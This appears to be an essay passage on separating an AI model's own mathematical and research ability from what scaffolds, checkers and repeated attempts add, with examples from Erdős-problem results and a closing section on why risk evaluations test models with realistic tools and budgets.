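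Another reply is that people also draft, test and discard. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes BACON, an early program that rediscovered scientific laws by looking for ratios, products and differences that stay constant. Kepler's third law, for example, can be found this way. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 years to orbit it. 5.2³ and 11.86² are both about 141, and the same calculation gives matching numbers for the other planets. If a program can find such a law by trying combinations, some of what people call creativity may also be guided search.

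Adamczewski and Bloom's remarks on mathematics strengthen this reply. They note that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to a known method. If we denied originality to every accumulation of small edits, we would also have to deny it to a good deal of human mathematics.

Trial and error is therefore no reason to dismiss a result, but people and AI are less alike in how they judge drafts. A mathematician can usually tell when an approach is failing, while AlphaEvolve's models depend on scoring code for that. Gowers expects any remaining advantage of people over AI to be in efficiency, so the relevant evidence is how many drafts each needs on the same problem and who or what rejects the bad ones.

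Another reply is that capability should be measured in the system as people use it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* takes this position and reserves the term "AI Scientist" for an integrated system that forms, tests and revises hypotheses. A language model that writes a research paper doesn't necessarily qualify. Tao also treats "AI can do research mathematics" as a template with blanks for the tools, cost, human supervision, field and success rate. With the blanks filled in, the claim describes a system under particular conditions.

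This is the right approach for finding out what the system can do, but not for answering a question about the model. Similarly, the fact that a person can see the moons of Jupiter through a telescope doesn't tell an optician how good that person's eyesight is. To find out how much of a system's ability belongs to the model, one has to test the model in other scaffolds and on other kinds of problem and see how much of the ability remains.

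### Three claims about generalization

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three different claims as one:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | How much does needing a scaffold count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| The system solves new problems | A literature check, and a full list of the problems attempted | Hardly at all |
| The model proposes useful steps on unfamiliar problems | A record of the proposals, with the decisive ones compared to earlier work | A little, depending on what the scaffold supplies |
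| The model does so reliably without feedback | Single attempts on a fixed set of new problems, with no outside checker during the attempt | A great deal |

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of new problem in 1% of its attempts. With 500 attempts and a perfect checker, the system has a 99% chance of success, so the claim about the system is true. If the correct attempts contain an unfamiliar step, the claim about useful proposals is also true. But someone who asks the model once and has no checker will get a wrong answer 99% of the time, so the model is not reliable. The practical need for the scaffold therefore counts heavily against the claim that the model is reliable, but not against the other two claims.

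The team found no earlier solution for five of the answers Aletheia produced in December 2025, which supports a modest claim about the system's ability to generalize. Feng and colleagues also say that its solution to problem 1051 uses a classical idea but does not obviously follow any earlier human argument. That is some evidence of a useful step on an unfamiliar problem. But 137 of the 200 graded answers were fundamentally flawed, even after Aletheia's own verifier had removed most of the original 700.

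Models have improved a lot since then, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of the FrontierMath Erdős problems in all ten of its attempts. The model could run Lean throughout, so its success was reliable but not independent of feedback. First Proof doesn't settle the matter either, because the average success rate of its four systems could be anywhere from 18% to 72%. The systems submitted 39 solutions, and seven of the problems received at least one that was good enough, so anywhere from 7 to 28 of the solutions could have passed.

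The clearest evidence that language models can be reliable without an outside checker still comes from olympiad problems, which people write to be solvable in a few hours. Results from single prompts suggest that models may also be reliable on open research problems, but to confirm this, companies would have to disclose the feedback available during the search and the false proofs as well as the correct ones.

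What a result shows also depends on what the scaffold supplies. If the scaffold contains an expert's hint with the main idea, the model's need for that hint counts against the claim about useful proposals too. If it consists only of more calls to the same model, the result counts in the model's favour, since every step came from that model. Liu's checking system OSVerify is an example of the second case, with one agent that proposes errors in a paper and another that decides whether they are real. In 12 rounds of review, three other models, including the newer GPT-6 Astra, had found no errors in a number theory manuscript. OSVerify, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one. GPT-5.6 Sol evidently had the knowledge to recognize the error, but this doesn't show that the model would have found it if simply asked to review the paper.

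### Why risk evaluations include scaffolds

People who evaluate the dangers of a model usually need to know what a system built on it could do. A developer may release only the model, but users can add their own tools, search loops and verifiers. Testing the model without them gives a lower limit on what it could help someone achieve. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) therefore asks developers to test models with scaffolding and tools like those expected in use, and to match the effort a realistic misuser would put into bringing out dangerous abilities.

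FrontierMath Erdős measures mathematical ability rather than risk, but it shows how much a low limit on attempts and budget can understate what a model can do. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems under the standard rules and five when the researchers allowed more attempts and larger budgets. The fixed budget is better for comparing models because every model gets the same help. But if the problems had been dangerous tasks, an evaluator who reported only the standard result would have missed three that a user with more money could complete.

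Reliability without feedback still matters for risk, because some tasks are much harder to check than others. Suppose a model succeeds once in 100 attempts. A user whose program tests each attempt in a minute would need less than two hours on average to find a success. If each test took a week in a laboratory, the user would need about two years.
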